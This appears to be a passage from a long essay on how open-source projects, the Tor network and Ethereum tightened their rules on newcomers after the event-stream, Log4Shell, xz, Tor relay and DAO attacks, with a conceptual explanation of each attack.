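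On 9 September the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, which later contained hidden malicious code. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code was encrypted and used the description of whichever program had loaded the package as the key, so it could be decrypted only inside its target, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. Inside Copay, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. Copay shipped several versions containing the code before anyone told npm about it on 26 November.

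Reading the public source code on GitHub wouldn't have helped much, because the attacker had added the malicious code only to the package that users downloaded. *The event-stream vulnerability*, an account from the industry foundation CNCF, points out that npm did not require a package to match its public source.

Many people blamed Tarr for handing a popular package to a stranger. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, dominictarr (2018) replied that sharing publishing rights had been "a widespread community practice" since npm's early days, and linked to Geisendörfer's advice. "It worked really well before bitcoin got popular," he added. He had written the package for fun, and argued that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package" once the fun is gone. He wanted users to either pay maintainers or share the work.

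npm deleted the malicious versions and took control of event-stream, but it did not announce any new rule about handing packages to strangers. Such a rule would have been hard to write. A ban on transfers would leave thousands of packages with owners who no longer look after them, which is also a security problem.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record events such as logins and errors. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a community member's feature that let the library look up information on other computers while writing a record. The library did not check where the request came from. Anyone who could get a particular line of text into a record, for example by typing it into a search box or a Minecraft chat, could make the server fetch and run code of their choosing.

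An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the Log4j flaw privately on 24 November 2021, but someone else made it public before a fix was available, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. Defenders then had to find every copy of the library inside thousands of other programs. One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw on its own networks. Attacks were less common than many experts had feared, but the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

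OpenSSL had barely any written procedures before Heartbleed, which was a plausible explanation for why the bug was missed. The Log4j flaw is harder to explain that way, because the project belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, which had clear roles for vetting, testing and approving code. The risky feature went through the standard process, yet the flaw remained in the code for eight years. The U.S. Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that volunteer projects lacked the resources for secure coding and expert audits, and it recommended more investment, training and paid maintenance.

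Money would have helped less than the board's list suggests. Christian Grobmeier, a Log4j maintainer, recalled in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* that many team members turned down offers of pay because of taxes or existing jobs. The article also promoted GitHub's own training and funding programme. During the crisis, some of the team stopped sleeping and felt they had to fix the library within days or close the project. The lasting change was to the software, which now leaves the lookup feature off unless a user turns it on, while the rules on who may contribute stayed the same.

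### PyPI's login rule

The Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python programmers get other people's code, imposed the first broad new condition on maintainers: two-factor authentication. An attacker who guesses or steals a maintainer's password can publish malware under the maintainer's name, and PyPI (2023) noted that attackers had already done this. Two-factor authentication blocks the simplest version of the attack by requiring something besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key.

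In July 2022 PyPI began to require two-factor authentication from maintainers of "critical" projects, the 1% with the most downloads over six months. It offered many of them free hardware keys. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2022) reported that maintainers could not opt out and that a project would keep the label indefinitely. The choice of projects was sometimes odd. In *A defunct project of mine has been categorized as "critical"*, skip asked how to remove the label from a package whose front page told people to use something else.

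The maintainer of atomicwrites, a popular package for saving files safely, got rid of the label by deleting the package and uploading it again, which reset its download count. The deletion also removed the old versions, so installation failed for every project that required a specific one. PyPI later restored those versions, according to the podcast Talk Python.

His protest started a second argument, about whether owners should be able to delete packages at all. In the discussion *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?*, an owner of several critical packages said he thought everybody should use two-factor login, and as a user he wanted protection from sudden deletions. But he worried that banning deletions would look like an attempt to take power from maintainers for the benefit of big companies that don't pay them. He had also dealt with abusive users who expected free support around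 the clock.

This objection is stronger than it first appears. Complying with the login rule took only a few minutes, but people were annoyed that their hobby had acquired duties because strangers found it useful, and that those strangers had decided what the duties were. Still, the opponents seem to have been a minority. Bitdefender reported that most members welcomed the rule, while TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing* described pushback from developers who thought it would slow them down.

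PyPI then extended the rule to everybody in stages. From August 2023, new users needed a second factor to manage a project, though not to log in or download (PyPI, 2023). From 1 January 2024, all accounts needed one. People who only install packages need no account (PyPI, 2023). *2FA Required for PyPI*, by the engineer in charge of safety there (Fiedler, 2024), describes months of blog posts, podcast interviews and emails to people who had just uploaded something without a second factor. Applying the rule to everyone also ended the complaint that only successful projects had to comply.

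Adoption among people who manage projects is now complete by definition, so publishing activity is a more useful measure of the rule's effect. Users created 130,000 new projects and uploaded 3.9 million files in 2025, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026). These totals don't show how many maintainers gave up, but they make it unlikely that the rule closed PyPI to newcomers.

The two-factor rule protects against less than its prominence suggests. In August 2022, attackers sent the first known phishing messages aimed at PyPI users, and a convincing fake login page can capture a typed code as well as a password. Hardware keys resist this, but PyPI doesn't require them. More importantly, two-factor login would not have stopped the event-stream attack, because Tarr willingly gave the attacker access.

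### The xz backdoor

The same weakness nearly led to a much larger disaster in 2024. Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a data compression tool that was maintained by one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin. An account called JiaT75, using the name "Jia Tan", contributed useful work for more than two years. Meanwhile, other accounts, quite possibly fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor*, a set of interviews with five open-source security specialists, recounts how he eventually made Jia Tan a maintainer.

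Jia Tan then changed the contact address that an automated bug-finding service had for the project, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor. The method resembled the one used in event-stream. Jia Tan disguised part of the malicious code as test files and included the step that activated it only in the release package, not in the public repository. On many Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

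Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux but not the stable ones that most companies run, and the US cybersecurity agency knew of no victims.

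Both sides of the old argument over whether open code is safer cited the episode as evidence. Tobie Langel, of the OpenJS Foundation, told DFRLab that "open source saved the day", since Freund could not have investigated a proprietary program in the same way. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council worried about how often security depends on one alert person, and observed that many eyes help only if they are looking. Scott's argument is stronger. Freund could trace the problem because the code was open, but he started looking because of a half-second delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Mitchell's *Not The Same Security Debate* added that the eyeballs slogan dates from a time when Linux was a newcomer that few people would bother to attack.

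The attack did more to undermine the other belief, that good code is enough to earn trust. In *Committed to Trust*, a 2022 study based on 27 interviews with owners, maintainers and contributors of open-source projects, Dominik Wermke and colleagues found that vetting varied widely and was often informal. People earned more access through a record of good contributions, as Jia Tan did.

No well-known project is on record as having banned anonymous maintainers because of the xz backdoor. Christopher Robinson, who chaired the technical council of the Open Source Security Foundation, told DFRLab that background checks were neither "economically nor socially acceptable" to open-source developers. His foundation and OpenJS instead told maintainers which warning signs to look for, after noticing that a few other projects had been approached in similar ways. Some projects already had identity rules.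 Debian had long relied on existing members to vouch for newcomers by signing their encryption keys, usually after meeting them. Linux had loosened its rule in 2023, when it stopped asking contributors for a "real name" and began to accept any "known identity".

This restraint was probably sensible. An attacker willing to spend two years on a compression tool could probably have found a plausible identity to go with it, while many honest volunteers would have refused to hand over documents. Restricting access to a few trusted people is also risky, since Jia Tan's attack relied on a lone, exhausted maintainer. In *Engineering Formality and Software Risk in Debian Python Packages*, Gaughan, Champion and Hwang compared how well developers maintained each of 182 packages with how widely people used it. They expected more neglect in projects where more people could approve changes, but found less.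 On a neglect score that ran from about −5 to 3, the difference between a project where almost nobody could approve changes and one where everybody could was about 1.4 points. The study doesn't establish which came first, since healthy projects may attract more people worth trusting.

### Linux removes maintainers with Russian ties

In October 2024 the Linux project excluded people because of who they were, or at least who they worked for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its most senior developers, removed about a dozen names from the file that lists who is responsible for each part of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most had Russian email addresses. In his note, he cited "various compliance requirements" and offered to restore people who supplied sufficient documentation, but he didn't name the requirements or the documents.

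Other developers asked for an explanation, and one proposed reversing the change. Linus Torvalds, the founder, refused, dismissing many of the complaints as the work of Russian trolls and mentioning that he was Finnish. Days later, James Bottomley, another long-standing developer, gave a fuller answer. He passed on legal advice that people employed by companies under American sanctions could not remain on the list. He apologised and explained that much of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. Some of those affected had worked on the kernel for years as volunteers, and one of them, Serge Semin, posted a long farewell to his colleagues.

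Nobody accused the removed maintainers of writing bad code, and their past work stayed in Linux. The removals would not have stopped another xz, because they targeted employers on a government list and would have missed an impostor with an American email address. If Bottomley's account of the law was right, the leaders had little choice about removing the maintainers. They could still choose how to announce it, and their announcement looks careless next to PyPI's long campaign for a much smaller demand. Members could protest but had no vote. No significant fork followed, but this is weak evidence of consent because few people have the resources to maintain a separate Linux kernel.

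### Conditions on publishing

Except for people whose employers were under sanctions, newcomers in 2024 could do nearly everything they could in 2013. Anyone could read, copy and fork OpenSSL, Log4j or xz, and could propose a change without showing identification. The new conditions applied at the last step, when code became official or reached the public. OpenSSL required a second approval, and PyPI required two-factor authentication. Both are narrow exceptions with no end date, like Wikipedia's rule on new articles. In 2026, some projects went further and closed themselves to outside contributors under pressure from AI.

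The larger loss was an informal willingness to trust newcomers. Jenkins's openness to new committers and Geisendörfer's advice were never formal rules that a community could repeal, but after event-stream and xz, a maintainer who gave commit access to a helpful stranger was taking a known risk. In DFRLab's interviews, Aeva Black, who worked on open-source security for the US government, advised maintainers to be cautious with anyone who "seems too eager" for access. This is good advice, but it most affects eager newcomers who mean well.

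## Tor's rules for relays and for use of the network, 2014 to 2026

Maintainers can read code that a stranger submits, but when a volunteer contributes a server to Tor, nobody else can see what it does with the traffic passing through it. Attackers exploited this several times between 2014 and 2021. In response, Tor removed more servers, wrote down its reasons for removing them and, in 2026, agreed that some new servers should wait before handling sensitive traffic. It did not restrict what people use the network for.

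### Three relays and nine voters

Tor Browser, the program most people use to reach the network, sends each connection through three relays, which are servers run mostly by volunteers. The first relay, the guard, receives the user's IP address but not the destination. The middle relay has only the addresses of the other two relays. The exit relay has the destination but not the user's address. The browser wraps the traffic in three layers of encryption and each relay removes one, so the exit relay can read or change anything that isn't also encrypted with HTTPS. Onion services, which Tor used to call hidden services, are websites that stay inside the network. Visitors reach them without an exit relay, and neither the visitor nor the website learns the other's location.

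This protection fails when one attacker runs both the guard and the exit, because the attacker can match the timing and amount of traffic at each end to learn who is visiting what. An attacker with a tenth of the capacity in each position has about a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of handling both ends of any one connection. The attacker can improve those odds by setting up many relays that appear to belong to unrelated volunteers, which is known as a Sybil attack.

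Every user also needs the same list of relays. If only one person knew of an exit relay, an attacker could attribute all its traffic to that person, as Murdoch and Mathewson point out in *Top changes in Tor since the 2004 design paper (Part 1)*. Nine servers called directory authorities, whose addresses come with Tor's software, vote on a new list every hour, according to Luo, Bhat and colleagues in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*. If most of them reject a relay, it drops off the list and users stop sending it traffic.

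This small group has always been able to exclude relays, and at first it had even more power. In 2004 Tor had 32 relays and three directory servers, whose administrators approved each new relay by hand. Users' software used the relay list from whichever directory server it had contacted last, so one dishonest administrator could have given it an entirely false list. Tor introduced voting in 2007 and now lets new relays join without anyone's approval, but control of the list has always been more centralized than the relays themselves.

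The people who run the authorities are mostly trusted volunteers. Under the Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations*, only a small minority may work for Tor or sit on its board, so that the organisation can't control the vote. The authorities choose their own members, although developers or users could replace them.

### The attack on onion services in 2014

On 30 January 2014, about 115 fast relays joined Tor from two blocks of internet addresses. Tor's scanner reported them at once, but the people monitoring the network decided the group was too small to worry about. It held about 6.4% of guard capacity, according to *Tor security advisory* by Tor co-founder Roger Dingledine (writing as arma, 2014).

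The attackers targeted people who ran or visited onion services. To reach an onion service, a browser first looks up the service's entry on a relay that stores such entries. When an attacking relay received a lookup, it sent the service's name back towards the user, coded as a pattern of two message types. If the attackers also ran the user's guard relay, they could read the pattern there and learn which IP address had looked up which service, but not whether the user then opened the site.

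Tor's staff found the attack because two researchers had planned a conference talk on a way of unmasking Tor users. Staff spent months trying to get details from the researchers, who eventually gave some hints about the message types. Staff then looked for the pattern on the live network, found the attacking relays and removed them on 4 July, more than five months after they had joined.

The speakers worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT/CC, the centre that adopted the 45-day disclosure rule. Dingledine thought they were probably responsible for the attack but couldn't confirm it. In February 2016 a federal judge confirmed it in the case of a man accused of helping to run an online drug market. The institute had identified his IP address during research funded by the Defense Department, and investigators had obtained it with a subpoena.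 The attack endangered everyone using onion services, but it also helped the police with a case of misuse.

Tor fixed the flaw in its software and planned to reduce each user's guards from three to one. Neither change excluded anybody. With hostile relays making up 6.4% of guard capacity, a user with three guards had about an 18% chance of having at least one hostile guard (1 − 0.936³), compared with 6.4% for a user with one.

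### Malicious exit relays in 2020

In May 2020 one group of relays held about 23% of Tor's exit capacity. They left most traffic alone but interfered with connections to a few cryptocurrency exchanges. When someone asks for the unencrypted version of such a site, the site normally redirects the browser to the encrypted one. The malicious exits blocked the redirect, opened their own encrypted connection to the exchange and passed an unencrypted copy to the user, which let the attackers read passwords or alter payment details. The user's main warning was a missing lock icon. The directory authorities removed the group in May and a replacement group with about 19% of exit capacity in June, according to the Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* of August 2020. The Tor Project didn't know whether anyone had lost money.

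Tor had recently created a Network Health team to look for malicious relays when the attack came. In April, it laid off a third of its staff because the pandemic had hurt fundraising, and it moved the team's members to other work. This left much of the detection to volunteers, in particular a pseudonymous researcher and relay operator called nusenu. In August, nusenu's *How Malicious Tor Relays are Exploiting Users in 2020 (Part I)* (2020) reported signs that the same attacker still ran more than 10% of exit capacity.

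Other operators were furious. Dingledine replied that the known attackers had been gone since June and that nobody had shown him any relays currently doing harm. He admitted that he wondered about some groups whose operators he didn't know, but he had no evidence against them. A few days later, nusenu wrote that other people had caught some of the suspects running the same attack tools. Waiting for proof had protected innocent operators he didn't know but left some attackers online.

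The attacker kept coming back, and in 2021 the number of exit relays jumped from about 1,500 to more than 2,500. Tor noticed within a day, but even after the removal of more than 1,000 servers, the attacker still had between 4% and 6% of exit capacity on 5 May, according to The Record's *Thousands of Tor exit nodes attacked cryptocurrency users over the past year* (2021). Tor Browser 11.5, released in July 2022, provided a more lasting defence by using only HTTPS connections unless the user agrees to an exception. This made the attack much less profitable without requiring Tor to guess which relay operators were honest.

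### KAX17

KAX17 is nusenu's name for an unknown operator who ran Tor relays from at least 2017, with more than 900 at the peak in a network of 9,000 to 10,000. Nobody has publicly explained what the operator wanted. At one point a user had a 16% chance of getting a KAX17 guard, a 35% chance of getting a KAX17 middle relay and up to a 5% chance of getting a KAX17 exit, according to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*.

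If the guard and exit figures applied at the same time, KAX17 handled both ends of about 0.8% of connections. That number understates the risk, because people keep the same guard for weeks or months while their exits change often. Someone with a KAX17 guard would have had about a 92% chance of getting a KAX17 exit at least once in 50 random choices (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The group's many guards and middle relays could also have helped it locate onion services.

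In 2019 nusenu noticed a pattern among relays that listed no contact details, and Tor removed the group's exits in October 2020 after receiving reports. In September 2021 Tor's own monitoring found more suspicious relays, and similar ones kept appearing as the authorities rejected them. At the end of October an anonymous user's tip led Tor to the rest. In early November the authorities removed roughly 600 relays, none of them exits. Georg Koppen, who works on network health at Tor, told operators that there was no evidence of an attack by these relays, but that attacks from their position were possible (Koppen (2021), in *Recent rejection of relays*). This was a much lower standard for removal than the one Dingledine had defended the year before.

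Koppen later gave three reasons why KAX17 had lasted so long: Tor had spent too little on its detection tools; volunteers, staff and the directory authorities hadn't always trusted each other; and the organisation wasn't set up for the work. Koppen's own account, *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022), dates the start of the Network Health team to January 2020.

KAX17 also makes it harder to judge operators' consent from what they wrote. According to The Record, the group joined Tor's mailing list using an email address from some of its early relays and argued there against removing its own servers, so some of the opposition to stricter rules came from the people those rules were meant to stop.

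### Rules for removal

In April 2020 Tor was still removing relays under unwritten guidelines. In *Guidelines and processes for our bad relay work*, Koppen (2020) listed examples of unacceptable behaviour, such as tampering with traffic, probing onion addresses and flooding the network with relays to unmask users. Tor had once allowed relays that tampered with exit traffic to keep working in other positions, but stopped after many of them turned out to be misbehaving in subtler ways too. The team discussed individual cases on a private mailing list.

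The Tor Project published its criteria for removing relays on 17 May 2021. It tries to contact the owner of a relay that seems misconfigured, but it gives no warning before removing one that it considers malicious. Staff and volunteers investigate relays and recommend what to do, and the directory authorities decide by majority vote. In the many uncertain cases, the authorities have to judge whether a relay is "a net help or a net harm to the network".

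The criteria mostly concerned attacks and concealment, but in November 2023 the authorities voted to remove a large number of relays because a third party was paying their operators in cryptocurrency tokens. In *Safeguarding the Tor network*, isabela (2023) called the scheme a threat to the network's integrity, reputation and volunteer spirit. Some of the relays also broke existing requirements, and some operators didn't understand which project they were contributing to or lived in places where running a relay was dangerous. These last points are a good argument for warning operators, and perhaps for removing some of them. The argument from volunteer spirit is weaker, since Tor had studied ways of paying operators and hadn't ruled them out. The scheme, then called ATOR, later built its own network from a copy of Tor's code.

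### A process for operators

Relay operators had no formal part in making these rules until March 2023, when Tor asked them for proposals. *Process for new policies and proposals for the Tor relay operator community* (gus, 2023) allows anyone to submit a draft, which operators discuss in public until they reach consensus. The heads of Tor's Network Health and Community teams then accept or reject it. If operators can't agree, the two heads may call a vote, but only among Tor's core contributors. Most operators therefore gained a better-organised way to express their views, which Frey and Schneider call affective voice, but little power over the outcome, which they call effective voice.

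Tor also limited what new rules could require. According to the Tor Project's *Evaluation criteria for solution to combat malicious relays*, nobody should have to pay a fee or get approval before running a relay, or provide a legal name, passport details, home address, phone number or photograph. People may contribute regardless of sanctions against the country where they live, a promise that Linux's leaders felt unable to make in 2024. Operators should also be notified of enforcement and be able to appeal.

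By December 2025, Tor expected each operator to run less than 20% of exit capacity and less than 10% of the network's total weight, a measure of how much traffic the authorities direct to each relay. The malicious group of May 2020 would have exceeded the exit limit, but the limit is unlikely to deter attackers who hide which relays they run. It matters more for honest operators who might grow too large.

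The newest rule delays when new relays can serve as exits. New exits can start handling users' traffic after a brief warm-up, so attackers have been able to quickly replace the ones they lose. Gus, GeKo and Hiro (2026), in *Lifecycle of a Tor exit*, proposed that each new exit work only in other positions for its first four days, while the team tests it. An earlier version of the idea had suggested a month or 45 days. Tor accepted the four-day wait in January 2026, though Koppen (2026), in *Tor exit relay lifecycle*, noted that developers still had to build it.

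A four-day wait should make throwaway relays more expensive while placing little burden on honest volunteers. It would not have stopped patient attackers such as the 2014 group, which ran its relays long enough to qualify as guards, or KAX17, which stayed for years.

### What operators objected to

Several operators complained that Tor was removing relays in secret. One asked what the 600 relays had done to deserve rejection if there was no evidence against them. In *Recent rejection of relays*, Georg (2021) replied, "I am afraid I can't give you any details," and explained that he was in an arms race with the attackers. That is a reasonable defence of keeping detection methods private, since KAX17 was reading the list. But it means operators can't check whether a particular removal was fair, and appeals are of limited use when operators don't know why their relays were removed.

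Others objected to the authorities having the power to expel relays at all. Ghislain (2020), in *>23% Tor exit relay capacity found to be malicious*, agreed with that year's removals but argued that the network should never expel a relay, "however bad someone thinks it is". He thought the authorities should instead publish lists of good and bad relays and let users choose. This would suit a decentralized network better, but it would bring back the problem of users having different lists, which makes them easier to tell apart. Tor's anonymity depends on users behaving alike, so Tor can't leave as much to individual choice as Ghislain wanted.

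In 2021, an operator called Jonas argued that if the Tor Project increasingly managed the network, Swiss and European law might treat it as an online platform, with all the duties that follow. He asked whether he should start sending it police requests about relays. Koppen answered that volunteers ran the network and that a majority of the directory authorities, not the Tor Project, had rejected the relays. But he also described the authorities as "a central part of our project", and they act largely on the recommendations of Tor's staff. No court seems to have considered the question.

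Some operators thought Tor was doing too little. In 2020 nusenu proposed an automatic cap on the share of traffic that unverified relays could handle. The cap would no longer apply once an operator passed a check of their contact details. The Tor Project was considering a similar limit, under which known operators would always carry at least half or three-quarters of the traffic. Opponents feared that any such plan would push out anonymous volunteers. Dingledine doubted that checking email addresses would help, because having to list an address and answer emails had not slowed the attackers. He preferred to build a community of operators who knew each other, since that would be hard to fake.

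When Tor asked for proposals for improving relay health in 2023, nusenu was surprised to see his old proposals on its slides, because core members had "practically rejected" them. He asked who would approve new proposals and whether the authorities would have to enforce them, and he thought Tor should settle that before inviting any. Gus (2023), in *Open call for proposals for improving the health of the Tor relay*, conceded that there was no formal process and promised to create one. When nusenu asked about the sponsor, Gus confirmed that the US State Department was paying for the work.

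Despite these complaints, there is little sign that operators left in large numbers. The Tor Project's *Consensus Health* page listed about 9,420 running relays in November 2026, within the typical range for 2021. This total does not measure turnover, and one person can run hundreds of relays, so it is only modest evidence that operators accept the rules.

### Onion services and abuse material

Tor has been much less willing to act against misuse by others, and in November 2007 its developers gave up one means of doing so. Onion services had published their entries through a small, fixed set of authorities, which could have refused to list a particular site. Tor moved the entries to ordinary relays chosen by a formula that changes daily. Murdoch and Mathewson say the reason was censorship resistance. As a result, no small group can vote to remove a website from the network, although a few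 people can still vote to remove a relay.

The most serious objection concerns sites that share images of child sexual abuse. In 2014 Gareth Owen and Nick Savage of the University of Portsmouth used their own relays to count lookups of onion services. More than 80% of the lookups were for abuse sites, though these were only about 2% of the services they found. Dingledine cautioned that police, anti-abuse groups and automated programs might account for many of the lookups, and that onion services carried only about 2% of Tor's traffic. Both points are fair, but neither shows that few people visit these sites.

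Brian Levine, a computer scientist who builds tools for investigating child exploitation, and Brian Lynn argued in *Lawfare* in 2020 that onion services were a failed technology that harmed children. Without onion services, a dissident could still use Tor to read a blocked newspaper on the ordinary web. The victims of abuse sites get nothing from the network and have no say in its rules. Removing onion services would mainly harm people who need to publish anonymously, and the news organisations and whistleblowers who use them to exchange documents.

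The Tor Project doesn't host onion services and can't find out who runs them or where, so it refers people who report abuse material to child-protection hotlines. It also objects to censorship on principle. In 2017, when the neo-Nazi website *The Daily Stormer* moved to an onion service, the Tor Project condemned the site but explained that it had designed Tor so that nobody could censor it, not even the Tor Project. Like the refusal to build access into PGP, this protects people whom a future government might want to silence, but it also protects some criminals.

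The principle is a better defence than the technical point that Tor can't take a site down, because Tor could in theory distribute a list of banned addresses and tell relays not to store their entries. The list would need constant updating, since operators of banned sites could create new addresses in seconds, and someone would have to examine illegal material to compile it. Governments would then demand additions. These are strong reasons not to build such a list, though not proof that it would do no good. Police have already shut down several large abuse sites on Tor by other means, such as hacking them, tracing payments or exploiting their operators' mistakes.

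Exit relay operators can refuse traffic to certain ports or addresses if they announce this publicly, but the Tor Project's *Expectations for relay operators* forbids them to use an address-lookup service that censors its answers. Relay operators must not record onion addresses, and researchers should consult Tor's safety board before studying the network. These rules protect visitors from the kind of surveillance that happened in 2014, but they make it harder for outsiders to repeat the Portsmouth count and find out how much of the traffic to onion services is abuse.

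## Ethereum reverses the DAO theft and declines later rescues, 2016 to 2018

Tor's developers redesigned onion services so that no small group could remove one, and Ethereum's founders made a similar promise about money and contracts. In July 2016, less than a year after the network opened, Ethereum's developers and most of its miners set that promise aside to undo a theft. A minority refused to go along and kept the unaltered ledger running. Two years later, after an accident froze another large sum, ether holders voted against a rescue that would not have taken money from anyone.

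### Unstoppable code

In 2016, people called miners used powerful computers to compete to add each new block of entries to Ethereum's shared ledger, or blockchain, and earned fees and new coins, called ether, for doing so. The ledger can also store programs called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Nobody can edit or stop a smart contract unless its author has built in a way to change it. Ethereum's website promised applications that would run "exactly as programmed", with no possibility of censorship or interference. Supporters shortened this idea to "code is law".

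The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. Investors used ether to buy tokens that would let them vote on which projects to fund. The German startup Slock.it designed it, and its website advertised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", according to Gerard's *The DAO*. By 28 May 2016 it had raised almost 12 million ether, about 14% of the total supply, from an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people, according to DuPont's *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (2017). The ether was worth at least $150 million, which made this the largest crowdfunding campaign on record. Twelve "curators", including Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, lent the fund credibility.

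Vlad Zamfir, an Ethereum researcher and one of the fund's curators, co-wrote *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016), which warned that the fund's rules gave investors reasons to vote against their real preferences. Programmers then publicized a coding flaw that affected many smart contracts. On 12 June, five days before the theft began, Stephan Tual of Slock.it assured investors that the flaw put no DAO funds at risk.

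### The theft and the waiting period

Suppose a smart contract holds 100 ether for several depositors, and 10 of those belong to an attacker. When someone withdraws, the contract looks up that person's balance, sends the ether and then sets the balance to zero. The order matters because a depositor can be another smart contract, which can run its own code when it receives ether, before the sender's code continues. The attacker's contract uses that moment to request another withdrawal. Its recorded balance is still 10, so it receives another 10 ether. After five nested withdrawals, the attacker has 50 ether from a deposit of 10. The attacker's code then stops making requests, and each of the five withdrawals finishes by setting the balance to zero.

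Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. The usual fix is to set the balance to zero before sending the money, so that a second request withdraws nothing.

The DAO's flaw was in its "split" function, which let dissatisfied investors move their share into a new fund, or "child DAO", with the same rules. On 17 June an unknown attacker exploited the flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a child DAO that people soon called the Dark DAO. The price of ether fell from $21.50 to $15.

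The DAO's rules then delayed the thief. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, posted the same day, Buterin (2016) explained that nobody could withdraw money from a new child DAO for about 27 days. In the thesis *The DAO*, Santos (2018) puts the full process at 34 days, which would have ended around 21 July. Meanwhile, a group of programmers exploited the same flaw to move the rest of The DAO's ether out of the thief's reach. The group included employees of Slock.it and of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of Ethereum's development.

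### Doing nothing, freezing the money or moving it

If Ethereum's members had done nothing, The DAO's investors would have lost between 30% and 100% of their money, according to an estimate on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016). The estimate was 30% if the rescuers could return everything they had secured.

The developers first planned a soft fork, which tightens the rules in a way that older software still accepts. Miners would refuse any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its child DAOs, so the stolen ether would remain frozen while people discussed what to do. Szilágyi (2016) stressed in *DAO Wars* that the freeze was temporary, that miners could lift it at any time and that it would reverse no transactions. Miners could vote for the soft fork by lowering the gas limit, which caps the computation in each block, from 4.7 million to 4 million or less by about 30 June.

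On 28 June, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer of Cornell University pointed out on Hacking Distributed that the soft fork would let anyone clog Ethereum almost for free. Ethereum normally charges a fee, measured in units called gas, for every step of a computation, even if the transaction fails. Under the soft fork, an attacker could send a program that performed a million pointless calculations and touched the Dark DAO only in its last line. Miners would have to run the whole program before discovering that the transaction was forbidden, and would then have to discard it without collecting a fee. They couldn't reliably screen out such programs, because there is no general way to find out what a program will do without running it.

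The Foundation warned users about its own software the same day. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) rated the problem's likelihood and severity as high and suggested that miners vote against the soft fork until someone found a better solution, and miners dropped the fork. A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same attack would work against any attempt by a majority of miners to block transactions based on what those transactions do. Ethereum's design therefore made a temporary freeze harder to carry out than a permanent transfer.

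The remaining option was the hard fork, a change that older software rejects, so everyone who wants to stay on the same ledger has to upgrade. At block 1,920,000, on 20 July 2016, the new software moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs into a recovery contract. Investors could then exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. The contract collected the tokens before paying, which is the safe order.

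Ethereum's ledger still contains the record of the theft and all the unrelated transactions that followed it, although many accounts say that Ethereum rolled the ledger back. Detrio (2017) explains in *EIP-779* that the fork left Ethereum's general rules as they were and made one "irregular state change", a transfer that no owner had signed and no contract had ordered. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, part of the network's technical specification, still includes this change. The developers kept the promise of a permanent record in a narrow sense, but broke the more important promise that nobody could interfere with a contract.

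### Who decided

On 15 July Wilcke (2016), who led the Foundation's main software team, wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single entity, including the Foundation, could make the decision. He announced that an online vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, would determine whether Geth, the Foundation's software, supported the fork by default. The count took place about 12 hours later.

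The vote was 87.28% in favor, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019). But Buterin (2017), in *Blockchain Governance Considerations*, puts turnout at only 4.5% of all ether, so the votes in favor represented about 4%. The format also favored the rich, and Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) later argued that such votes are inherently open to bribery. The Foundation could reasonably cite the vote as a sign of support among people who were paying attention, but hardly as the consent of ether holders in general.

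Miners gave a stronger signal. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85% of them were mining on the forked chain. But some had strong reasons to follow the majority whatever they thought of the fork. One mining pool, a group that shares its earnings, supported the fork even though its members voted 65% against it. The larger pools were supporting the fork, and the pool didn't want to risk its members' income on a chain that might fail.

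The Foundation had considerable influence throughout. Its developers wrote much of the code, and it chose the voting tool and the deadline. Geth accepted the fork unless users started it with a special option, and most people don't change their software's defaults. After the split, the Foundation committed its resources to the forked chain, which kept the Ethereum name.

Several of the people involved also had a stake in The DAO. Buterin and some of his colleagues were curators, and critics accused Ethereum's core developers of investing heavily in the fund and arranging their own bailout. Because investors used pseudonyms, outsiders couldn't measure the conflict of interest. A leaked chat from the day of the theft made the suspicion worse. According to Santos, Foundation members and Slock.it staff privately asked exchanges to halt trading, and Foundation members offered to cover the exchanges'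 losses. Secrecy was defensible for a few hours, since publishing a plan could have helped the thief defeat it, but it's much harder to defend giving voters half a day's notice a month later.

### Ethereum Classic

The day after the vote, a group connected to the Russian cryptocurrency site Bit Novosti announced that it would keep the unaltered chain going. Ethereum co-founder Charles Hoskinson soon joined and assigned some of his company's developers to the effort. People had expected the old chain to die, but the exchange Poloniex began trading its coin, now called ether classic, and other exchanges followed.

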